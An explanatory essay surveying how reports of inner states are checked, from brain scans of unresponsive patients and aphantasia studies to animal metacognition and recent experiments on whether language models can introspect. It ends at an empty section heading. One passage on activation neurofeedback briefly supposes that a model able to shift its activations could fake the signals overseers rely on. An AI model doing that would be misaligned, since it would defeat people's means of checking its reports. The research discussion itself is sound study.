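Owen and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman five months after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, and at other times to imagine walking through her house. In healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the walk activates areas involved in navigation. Her brain responded as theirs did.

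Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the response automatically, as a familiar word can even in an unconscious person. Owen's team replied that the activity had lasted the whole half-minute until they told her to rest. They also played healthy volunteers a sentence that mentioned tennis but didn't ask them to do anything, and it produced no such lasting activity. This makes the automatic explanation much less likely.

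Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, then used the two tasks as a code. Of 54 patients, five could produce the right brain activity on request. The team asked one of these patients six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. Five of his answers were readable, and all five were correct. Random answers would all be correct one time in 32, so the score isn't overwhelming by itself, but chance also wouldn't have produced half-minute stretches of the right brain activity. Doctors still couldn't communicate with him at the bedside.

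Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested many more patients in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, using scanners, scalp electrodes or both. Of the 241 who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 performed the mental tasks. Of the 112 who did visibly respond, only 43 (38 per cent) performed them.

The test therefore misses most of the patients who should pass it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an unresponsive patient can understand and follow instructions, and that patients who can do so pass 38 per cent of the time, while those who can't pass by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the patient passes, the doctor's estimate should rise to about 77 per cent. If the patient fails, it should fall only to about 22 per cent, so a family learns very little from a scan that shows no response.

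### People who see nothing in the mind's eye

When asked to picture an apple, most people say they see something, however faint. Some say they see nothing, a condition known since 2015 as aphantasia. The 2001 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* suggested that people who deny having imagery might have the same experiences as everyone else but think "seeing" is too strong a word to describe them.

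Keogh and Pearson (2018), in *The blind mind*, tested 15 people who said they couldn't form mental images. When one eye is shown a green pattern and the other a red one, people usually see one pattern at a time rather than a mixture. If they have just imagined the red pattern, they are more likely to see the red one first. Imagining a pattern had this effect in a comparison group of more than 200 people, but not in the 15. If the two groups had differed only in how they described their experience, imagining should have affected both equally.

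People do have to report which pattern they saw, so someone who guessed the experiment's purpose could give the expected answer. To check for this, the researchers sometimes showed a real mixture of the two patterns to see whether people would still claim to have seen the one they had imagined.

Kay and colleagues (2022) found a sign of visual imagery that depends less on people's cooperation. In *The pupillary light response as a physiological index of aphantasia*, they asked people to look at bright or dark triangles and then imagine them. The 42 students had smaller pupils when they imagined bright triangles than when they imagined dark ones, as they would when looking at real light, and the difference was larger when they reported more vivid images. The pupils of 18 people with aphantasia responded normally to the real triangles but showed no clear difference when these people tried to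 imagine them.

The 18 were apparently trying. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and theirs were wider when they had to imagine four triangles than when they had to imagine one. But their effort didn't produce the pupil response that goes with an image.

These groups are small and made up of volunteers who had noticed that they lacked imagery. Using brain scans, Chang and colleagues (2025) could tell from activity in the visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although the activity didn't resemble the activity when they saw the pattern. Perhaps their brains form something like an image that they never experience. Pupil measurements and brain scans can't show this on their own, because the only evidence that the experience is missing is that people say so.

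### Sincere and wrong

Sincere people can be badly mistaken about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected dozens of examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

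Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People explain their choices using a general theory about why people choose things, and they are right when the theory happens to be right. Nobody's theory includes a preference for stockings on the right, so people don't give position as a reason for choosing a pair.

If people know the causes of their own judgements by looking inward, they should describe those causes better than a stranger who only guesses. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by having students read about a job applicant and rate her. They varied the details between students, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview, so that they could calculate how much each detail affected the ratings. The students' accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of other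 people who had only heard the list of details. Neither the accounts nor the guesses matched the real effects, except for ratings of the applicant's intelligence.

Later researchers found that people sometimes explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson's group asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave for swapped ones, and found very few differences. A listener couldn't have told the two kinds of reasons apart, though this doesn't prove that people also invent their reasons for real choices.

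All these people were wrong about causes, but a checker shouldn't assume that they would be as wrong about their mental states. A shopper may know that she prefers the fourth pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings have confused the causes of a decision with the decision process itself, which is what people introspect. This argument has some merit, because an effect of position shows up only when somebody compares many shoppers. The researchers therefore had evidence that no single shopper could have found by introspection, however good.

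Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, also objects to overgeneralising. He asks people only what they were aware of when a beeper sounded, and never asks why. He points out that Nisbett and Wilson themselves exempted methods that interrupt a process as it happens and coach people in describing it.

Reports of past mental states are less reliable. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people changed their opinions as a result of writing essays against them. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants said they had always held their new opinion. Their earlier questionnaires showed that this was false, though they might have been right about their current opinion.

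Evidence about present states can be hard to interpret even when a person's report conflicts with their behaviour. In another of the experiments, people with a fear of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat staying calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than other people did, but said they were just as frightened. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that these people were unaware of a change in themselves, but they may equally have been as frightened as ever and a little braver.

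### The dolphin's third paddle

An animal can't say it is unsure, but it can act on its doubts if the experimenter gives it a way to. Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, trained a dolphin named Natua to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 cycles per second and another for any lower tone. The task was very difficult when the lower tone was close to 2,100. A third paddle let him skip the trial and get an easy one instead. He used it mostly for the tones he often got wrong, as people did in the same task. He also swam fast towards the paddles when the tone was easy, and hesitated when it wasn't.

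Natua may have pressed the third paddle in response to the tone itself, without knowing that he was unsure. He had heard these tones many times, and pressing either of the first two paddles after a tone of about 2,090 cycles had often brought him no fish. He might have learned to press the third paddle for such tones just as he learned to press the second for low ones.

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) designed an experiment that this explanation doesn't fit. A monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared. After a delay, the monkey usually chose whether to take a memory test or decline it. If it took the test, it had to pick the picture out of four, and it got a peanut only if it was right. If it declined, it always got a less tasty pellet. On a third of the trials, it had to take the test.

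Hampton's two monkeys did better on memory tests they had chosen to take than on those they had to take. When they chose, there was no picture on the screen that they could have learned to avoid. In some trials, Hampton showed no picture at the start, and the monkeys declined the test more often, as they should if they were consulting their memory.

Other experiments have challenged the learning explanation. Smith and colleagues (2006) gave macaques their results only after every four trials, and out of order, so that the animals couldn't connect a reward or penalty with a particular pattern. The macaques still skipped the difficult trials. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) taught two monkeys to bet on their own answers in tasks such as judging the sizes of shapes. When the monkeys moved to a memory task, they bet sensibly from the start, although they had never been rewarded for betting on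 it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks animals could produce even results like these without knowing their own minds. An animal with a weak belief about which answer is right will have a weak urge to give it, so the guaranteed pellet will seem more attractive. It can weigh the two urges without thinking *about* its belief. In Hampton's experiment, a faint memory could have that effect directly.

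The experiments don't rule this out, and perhaps no choice between a peanut and a pellet could. But they do show that the monkey's choice gives a checker information about the state of its memory that watching the screen would not. The choice is therefore a report for this purpose, even if the monkey has no idea that it is making one.

### A key for "nothing there"

People with damage to the primary visual cortex may insist they can't see anything in part of their visual field. If researchers persuade them to guess, some can point to a light there with surprising accuracy. This is called blindsight, and identifying it depends on the contrast between what patients can do and what they say. A monkey with the same damage can also reach for the light, but nobody could tell whether it saw the light or was only "guessing".

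Cowey and Stoerig (1995), in *Blindsight in monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would report seeing lights that they could locate. Three of the monkeys lacked the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. In the first task, they had to touch a light when it flashed in the affected half of their visual field, and they did this almost perfectly. In the second task, they learned to touch a light if one appeared in the good half, and otherwise to touch a panel that meant "no light". When the researchers then flashed a light in the affected half on a few trials, the monkeys nearly always touched the "no light" panel. A fourth monkey, with an undamaged brain, touched the light.

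This closely resembles a patient saying that he saw nothing. But the monkeys had learned the second task with lights only in the good half. A monkey that dimly saw a strange flicker on the other side might have judged it closer to no light than to the lights it knew. The undamaged monkey's result makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the new light would have looked normal to that monkey. Stoerig and Cowey later tested four men with similar damage alongside a monkey, so that they could compare key presses with what the men said. The comparison helps to interpret the monkey's response only because the men could describe what they saw.

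### Who vouches for the correlate?

Researchers learned what imagining tennis does to the brain by scanning people who said they were imagining it. They learned that the pupil response goes with vivid images because people told them how vivid their images were. If researchers use reports to validate these correlates and then use the correlates to validate reports, the procedure might be epistemically circular, and no better than Roxanne checking her petrol gauge against itself.

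It differs from Roxanne's procedure because the results could have contradicted the reports. The pupils of people who reported vivid images might have behaved like everyone else's. People who said they had no imagery might have shown the usual effect in the red and green illusion, or the illusion and the pupil test might have given conflicting results. When measurements that work in different ways agree with each other and with the reports, the simplest explanation is usually that they all depend on the same state. Some results didn't rely on reports of inner states. Monti's patient correctly answered questions about his family, including his father's name, which anyone could look up.

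The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold, then used good thermometers to correct those feelings. For example, well water feels cool in summer and warm in winter, though its temperature hardly changes. People still trust thermometers even though they were first checked against sensation. In the same way, the recording of the German dreamer's question is better evidence than his memory of it, even though sleep researchers first linked REM sleep with dreaming by waking people up and asking them.

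This process can't correct a mistake that everyone always makes. In the 1940s and 1950s many Americans said that they dreamed mostly in black and white, and today few do. Perhaps their dreams changed, or perhaps people who grew up with black-and-white films misdescribed them. If everyone makes the same mistake, researchers who calibrate a correlate of colour in dreams against those reports will build the mistake into it.

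Some philosophers doubt that the process starts with what people say. Parrott (2025), in *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, argues against Anil Gomes, who holds that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge about other minds. On Parrott's preferred view of testimony, a speaker who tells you something gives you her assurance. To learn from it, you must already know that she intends to inform you, a fact about her mind that you can't learn from testimony. He thinks you learn it from expressive behaviour, such as smiles, frowns and cries of pain.

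If Parrott is right, parents know that their babies are in pain long before the babies can say so, and we have evidence for checking reports and their correlates besides checking them against each other. But this helps mainly with minds whose expressions we can read, and we can easily misread a dolphin, whose jaw is shaped like a smile whatever it feels.

### Taking people at their word

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed a cautious policy for handling reports of experiences that have no known correlate yet. He called it heterophenomenology, the study of experience from another person's point of view. The researcher records what people say and treats it as an account of how things seem to them, while staying neutral about whether it is true. Dennett compares her to an anthropologist who studies a tribe's belief in a forest god. The anthropologist lets the believers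 say what the god is like and doesn't argue with them, but he has to explain their belief, and he may do that without assuming the god exists.

Under this policy, a researcher knows only that a woman with aphantasia believes she has no mental images. She may believe this because she has none, or because she has them and describes them oddly. The researcher then looks for what explains the belief, and the pupil experiment is a good example.

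In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997), Goldman objects that scientists aren't as neutral about introspective reports as Dennett recommends. He argues that they use the reports as evidence for the states people describe, not merely for people's beliefs about those states. When a patient with blindsight says that he saw nothing, researchers conclude that he had no visual experience. If they were neutral, they could conclude only that he believed he had none, and they wouldn't have discovered blindsight.

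Many scientists say they accept only public methods, which different investigators can apply to the same question. Introspection isn't public, since only one person can introspect a given mind. Goldman therefore thinks scientists should give up this requirement and keep using introspective reports. He also thinks they don't have to prove introspection reliable by independent means first, because nobody can do that for perception or memory either.

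Dennett can fairly reply that the researcher only starts out neutral, and may come to accept a report after investigating it, as researchers did with lucid dreams. He and Goldman therefore nearly agree about reports that have a correlate, but they still disagree about cases like Mayer's. On Goldman's view, Mayer's report of an imageless thought was some evidence that he had one, though perhaps not much after Titchener's students reported the opposite. Dennett would treat the report as evidence of how Mayer's thinking seemed to him, and a psychologist would next have to find out whether the Würzburg laboratory had taught him to see it that way.

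Goldman describes what researchers do with ordinary people better than Dennett does, and the researchers' practice is reasonable because human reports of present sensations have mostly held up where anyone could check them. But that record covers only humans, so Alston's warning about his weakest kind of privileged access applies. Dennett's neutral starting point is safer for a claimant with no such record, such as a language model that learned from human writing how people describe their feelings.

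## Checking what language models say about their own states

Late in 2024, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its writing process. According to the description, it had jotted down phrases, pictured a herd on the savanna, picked a simple rhyme scheme, and read the poem aloud several times, making small changes until it felt right. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that the model had no way to read anything aloud.

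A language model learns to predict how text continues, and its training text includes many accounts of how people write poems, fall in love and feel pain. It can imitate these accounts to produce a convincing description of an inner life, whether or not it has any access to its own states. A fluent report is about equally likely either way, so it provides almost no evidence for or against access. Learning these descriptions from text doesn't show that the model lacks access, since people also describe real feelings in words they learned from others.

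A language model turns its text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that recalculate them. The last layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Anyone who has the model's files can record all the activations, change some of them, or repeat the same calculation a thousand times, an advantage that no doctor or sleep researcher has. But the activations aren't labeled, so the checker still has to find out which of them make up a state that the model could truthfully report.

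### Two standards for a self-report

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This standard doesn't require consciousness or the direct inner view that some philosophers think people have. The elephant report doesn't meet the standard. Its line about a rhyme scheme loosely fits what happened, since the rhymes at the start of the poem did influence the later ones, but by far the most likely source of the description is people's descriptions of writing.

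In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think the causal standard is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature, and when he wakes, he reads the thermometer and correctly says he has a fever. His fever caused his report by way of the thermometer, but anyone else in the room could have learned about it the same way.

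One proposal, which this report calls the outsider standard, is that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The proposal limits the outsider's computation because someone with a copy of the model and unlimited time could work out anything the model could. If she would need a week of computing to find out what the model can reliably report in one sentence, the report is useful to her, but she gains nothing by asking if she could find out just as easily herself.

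### A model guesses its own temperature

The two standards lead to different conclusions about a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a token, such as a word, has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). For example, if three possible next words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1, the least likely has a probability of about 2 per cent at temperature 0.5 and about 16 per cent at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable and more likely to wander.

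The program applies the temperature after the model has calculated its scores for the next word, so the setting can affect the activations that produce those scores only through the words already generated.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature setting, it usually denied having one, and some answers confused it with body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

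Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, and the model's reasoning about that sentence produced the report. They meant the examples to illustrate a definition and note that the model sometimes got the answer wrong.

An outsider who read the same sentences could reason the same way, so the procedure fails the outsider standard. Song, Lederman and colleagues also doubted that the procedure tracked temperature very well. They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs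 (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants.

Next, each model judged sentences that it or one of the others had written at clearly high or low temperatures. The models did no better than chance, and a model that had just written a sentence judged it no more accurately than a different model that read it.

This is good evidence that these models can't detect their own temperature setting, but weak evidence about whether they can detect anything else. The program applies the setting after the model's own calculation, so asking the model about it is a little like asking Nunez what was happening behind the walls, where he couldn't see. A fairer test would ask about something the activations contain.

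### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on examples to answer questions about how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be. To make the comparison fair, they also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it.

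This seems to meet the outsider standard. If the two models had learned equally well from the examples, the first must have had another source of information. Binder and colleagues suggest that it may simulate itself, working out internally what it would have answered and then reporting the second character of that answer.

Self-simulation would also explain the limits of this ability. On questions about long answers, the models often did no better than someone who always guessed the most common behaviour, perhaps because they couldn't simulate so much text before replying. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Whether a model would be swayed is especially important to a checker, because it affects how far she can trust the model's other answers.

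Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for why the first model predicts itself better than the second model does. Models that differ in their original training may learn differently from the same examples, so the second could be worse at predicting the first only because the two are different. If so, a model nearly identical to the first would predict it as well as the first predicts itself.

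They tested for this with 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Some were almost identical, such as two versions of one model that had started training from different random values. None had special training in self-prediction.

In one experiment they used pairs of sentences that differ in a small grammatical detail, as "The cats sleep" differs from "The cats sleeps". They measured a model's underlying preference between the sentences directly:

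preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

P is the probability that the model assigns to that sentence. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable. They then compared its answers with its own preferences and with every other model's preferences.

The models did well on grammar, whether judged by their preferences or their answers. But their answers correlated only weakly with their preferences, at no more than 0.25, and a model's answers matched a near-twin's preferences about as well as its own. Once Song, Mahowald and Hu accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched another model's. The result was the same when they asked the models which of two words better continued a passage, even when the passage was a string of random words and there was no right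 answer for the models to agree on.

Their near-twins are a better control than Binder and colleagues had, but their question is less suitable. They asked which sentence was better English, and a model could answer from what its training text contained about grammar, without using its own probabilities. A person who says that "The cats sleeps" is wrong isn't necessarily reporting how likely she would be to say it. Binder and colleagues asked models about themselves and trained them to answer, so the two results don't contradict each other. Self-prediction may need training, or it may come partly from the difference between the models. Testing near-twins with Binder's questions could help separate these explanations.

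### Labels that an outsider can guess

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) asked models about their activations more directly. They had a model read many sentences, calculated a number from its activations for each one, and used that number to sort the sentences into two labeled groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its own activations.

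Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated this with two sizes of Llama 3.1. The sentences described actions that were morally fine or wrong, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. A model could have labelled many of them correctly based on whether the action was wrong, without detecting its own activations. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues made new labels from an arbitrary feature of the activations that was unrelated to morality. Accuracy then fell almost to the level achievable by always choosing the more common label.

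On another version of the task, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model. It was trained only on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them, so it had no access to anything the model computed from them.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Steinmetz Yalon's team gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured the model's original belief and the false one, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about its original belief, while a classifier that saw only the two names, France and Rome, was right 50 per cent of the time. The classifier also did at least as well as Llama on the false belief, and at least as well as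 a second model, Gemma 3 27B, on both beliefs. Singh and colleagues think the classifier may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

The models may still have used some inner access in these tests, but a checker can't conclude that they did when a classifier without such access could do as well.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, set a task that an outsider couldn't solve from the text. In human neurofeedback, people watch a circle that grows when their brain activity moves in a certain direction, and try to make it bigger without being told what controls it. Aoki and colleagues told a model to write the same sentence 50 times, gave it a score each time, and asked it to make the score as high as possible without explaining how the score worked. In one version, a classifier calculated the score from how positive or negative the model's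 activations looked.

Aoki and colleagues tested two sizes each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. The words had to stay the same, so a model couldn't succeed by writing something more cheerful, as it could in an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had concluded that models could control their activations. Some sessions rewarded more positive activations, some rewarded more negative ones, and others gave random scores. At the middle layer, the activations drifted in the positive direction in all three conditions. Across all the models, layers and types of sentence, the scores sometimes had an effect, but it was small and inconsistent.

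That is mildly reassuring for people checking a model's reports, because a model that could shift its activations at will might fake the signs they rely on. It is weaker evidence that models can't *notice* their activations, since people can feel their hearts racing without being able to slow them. The feedback was also unreliable, because the classifiers that produced it were right about only 73 per cent of test sentences on average.

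### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models a version of Victor's two-ball test. He used a method called concept injection, in which he added a pattern of activations representing a concept to the model's own activations while it was running. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and that only some trials would include an injection. The model then had to say whether it detected one.

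An outsider who read only the text would have to guess the answer. Singh and colleagues accept that the design therefore requires privileged access. As they describe his results, Claude models detected some of the injections and rarely reported one when there was none.

A detector that misses most cases can still be informative if it rarely gives false alarms. Suppose a model reports an injection in 20 of 100 trials that contain one and in 1 of 100 that don't. A "yes" multiplies the odds of an injection by 20, while a "no" lowers them by only about a fifth. As with the brain scans of unresponsive patients, a checker would learn much more from a success than from a failure.

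Singh and colleagues ran the experiment on open models because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the original Claude model. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern as Claude, and Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the pattern, but Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection.

Singh and colleagues then asked what the successful models were detecting. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model could pass by noticing only that something was odd. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama and Qwen3 often reported these trials as injections, which might have been the best answer available, since the only other option was that nothing had happened. But when the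 researchers added a third option, for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed.

These models therefore can't reliably tell an altered activation from a strange prompt, but they might still detect an unusual state and be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine inner monitor could make this mistake. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but could still have been right that they preferred it.

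Singh and colleagues summarise another criticism from Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models detect that something is wrong but can't identify the injected concept. Even a correct identification might not show that a model had noticed the concept, because adding the pattern for elephants makes a model more likely to write about elephants whether or not it has noticed anything.

### Does the model have to represent its own states?

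Singh and colleagues think that even a model with privileged access might not be introspecting in the strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably, and no outsider who saw only the text could match it, but it would not be thinking about its own states. For Singh and colleagues, strong introspection requires a system to form a representation of another of its representations. Carruthers raised a similar doubt about Hampton's monkeys, whose choices might have come directly from a faint memory.

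A checker who only wants to know whether someone has altered the activations can use the alarm without settling this. The difference matters when she wants to rely on reports about other states, because an alarm for large activations would not help her find out whether the model was unsure or had a hidden preference. In the earlier formula, the alarm's perfect record would raise *r*, the accuracy on checked questions, but not *t*, the chance that the same competence covers the unchecked ones. Evidence about how the model produces its reports could raise *t*.

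### Washing machines for Gregor Samsa

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that kind of evidence. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other features. Each character had a random weight for each feature, and the right choice was the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples showed the choices but never mentioned the weights.

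In a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state how heavily it weighted each feature, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model couldn't look back at its earlier choices, and it couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random. This design avoids a problem that Song, Mahowald and Hu raise about an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure computer code and found that the models described their own code as insecure. Those models might have learned from their original training text to associate insecure code with such descriptions.

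The largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could describe its choices:

| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between choices and self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. Nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports stayed inaccurate. Tests of small models could easily miss an ability that appears only in larger ones, which is a reason for caution about the negative results above.

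Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the model that produced its choices with the parts that produced its reports. They built 32 pairs of models and trained each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every newly trained part contributed to each task, then measured how similar the contributions were across the two tasks. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. They also tested each model on one task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their performance.

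This is the best evidence here that a report and the behaviour it describes can have a common cause inside a model. The accurate models are therefore less likely to have learned a separate description that happened to be right. A checker can also calculate the similarity without reading the report.

The method is much less useful for judging a single model, because the scores vary widely. If both groups follow bell curves with the spreads that Atkinson and colleagues report, a score of 0.34 multiplies the odds that a model is an accurate reporter by about 11, while a score of 0.08 divides them by only about 4. The scores might also partly reflect extra training, because Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate reporters on the 3,000-step model and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step model.

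The reports may still fail the outsider standard. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 self-reports for each character, but estimated the weights behind the model's behaviour from only 16 choices. An outsider could make the same estimate with less computing than the model used for its reports. A report can draw on the internal state it describes and still fail, because the standard measures whether asking the model saves the checker any effort.

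### When a model says it is conscious

In each of these experiments, the researchers could compare the model's report with something else, such as a temperature setting, an injected pattern or a set of weights. If a model says that it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, nobody agrees on what to compare with that report. The model's words alone are little help in judging whether the report is true. *The Problem of Other AI Minds* (Babic and Wilson, 2026) cites an observation by Udell and Schwitzgebel that AI systems will say yes when asked if they are sentient, and also when asked if they are not sentient.

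Babic and Wilson argue that we can't establish whether today's AI systems, or their likely successors, are conscious. They start from the problem of other minds, which is how each of us can know that anyone else is conscious when we have direct access only to our own consciousness. They accept that the usual answers work for other people and some animals, but argue that none works for AI.

One argument by analogy is that other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so they probably have feelings too. Babic and Wilson reply that similar behaviour supports such a conclusion only if it plausibly has a similar cause. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, which explains the resemblance without any feelings. Imitation is also a simpler explanation of what a model says than consciousness is, which undermines the argument that consciousness is the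 best explanation.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test that would remove this explanation. Developers would keep a system from learning about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death. If it handled them easily, it would presumably be drawing on its own experience. This is a blind test because it tries to keep the system from getting the answers in any ordinary way. Babic and Wilson object that hardly any human writing would be left to train on, because almost all of it refers to feelings and perceptions. They add, following Udell and Schwitzgebel, that something other than consciousness might explain success equally well.

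A checker could instead start from scientific theories of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues (2023) listed properties that various theories treat as signs of consciousness, so that researchers can look for them in AI systems. Babic and Wilson argue that the theories don't extend to AI systems, because scientists tested them on people, who can report their experiences, and on animals with similar nervous systems. The results may show that a process accompanies consciousness in a brain, but they don't show that the same process would be enough to make a computer conscious.

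Babic and Wilson stress that none of this shows that AI systems lack consciousness. A system might be aware of its own experiences even if every outside test came out negative, and we would have no way of knowing.

Their claim that nobody can find out how a large model works inside is a weak point. They consider methods that vary the inputs or fit a simpler model to the results, and rightly say that many different mechanisms could produce the same results. But Atkinson and colleagues switched parts of a model on and off and observed the effects, which tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers may therefore be able to establish whether a model has some of the properties on Butlin's list.

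The strongest reply to the rest of the argument is that it requires too much. Babic and Wilson are willing to extend conclusions about human brains to birds and octopuses, whose brains are structured very differently, so they need a reason to think that being made of neurons matters more than those differences. Experiments on humans can't provide one, because all the participants had neurons. If nobody knows whether the material matters, finding the right processes in a computer should raise the odds that it is conscious somewhat, though people will dispute by how much. Babic and Wilson could accept this, since evidence can raise the odds of consciousness without establishing it.

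Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested in 2023 that self-reports might contribute to such evidence. In Comșa and Shanahan's description of the proposal, developers would train a model to answer checkable questions about itself accurately, hoping that it would develop a general ability to introspect and use it to answer questions about consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan worry that nobody would know what mechanism produced the answers, though methods like Atkinson's might eventually help identify it. If such a model reported being in pain, a checker would have more reason to take the report seriously than if it came from an ordinary chatbot. But to estimate how much more, the checker would need other cases in which a machine had reported pain and someone had found out whether the report was true.

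## What to believe when no test is available

Nobody has such cases yet, so someone who hears a machine report pain has to decide without a test how far to believe it. People make similar decisions about each other every day. A traveller in a new city asks a stranger the way to her hotel and follows his directions.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to believe him. David Hume held that we believe testimony, or what other people tell us, because experience has taught us that it usually fits the facts. His followers, called reductionists, say that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Thomas Reid thought testimony was a basic source of knowledge, like sight. His followers, called non-reductionists, say that a listener may believe what she hears unless something counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*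 describes a problem for each view. Reductionists seem to deny that three-year-olds can learn from their parents, whose record they haven't had time to check. Non-reductionists seem to let people believe any anonymous blogger they have no reason to doubt.

Tyler Burge gave an ambitious defence of Reid's side in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything she can understand that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He argued that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational speaker, and that a rational being has reliable ways of finding things out, so an intelligible statement is, other things being equal, a sign of truth. This argument doesn't rely on how often people tell the truth, and as Graham (2016) points out in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, it applies equally to a human, a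 Martian or an intelligent blob.

### A diary in the forest

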